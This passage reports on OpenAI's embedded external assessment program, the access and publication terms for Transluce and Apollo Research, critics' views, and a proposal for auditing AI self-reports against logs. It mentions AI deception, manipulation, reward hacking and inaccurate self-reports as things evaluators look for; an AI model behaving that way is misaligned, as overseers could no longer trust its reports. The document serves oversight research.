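OpenAI announced four assessors on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Transluce's assignment, described in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, is closely related to self-evaluation because Transluce will assess how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. The pilot lasts six weeks from early December, and Transluce accepts no payment for it. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for further access, and Transluce does not consider its access comparable to an employee's. Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally, but it will disclose which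 requests OpenAI declined.

Apollo Research has a team of six in OpenAI's safety program for four months. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes terms that let OpenAI request redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but argues it falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI CEO Sam Altman promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same criticism from many safety researchers.

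In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it, and no settled way to fund them.

The announced assessments concern alignment, safeguards and the pace of research more than stated confidence, but the same access would allow good audits of self-reports. An outside team could draw its own sample from real work, compare each report with the logs, and have people or a different company's model do the grading. It could also publish more of its evidence than METR was able to, since readers could learn very little about how a developer built its model from a count such as 49 errors in 200 results.
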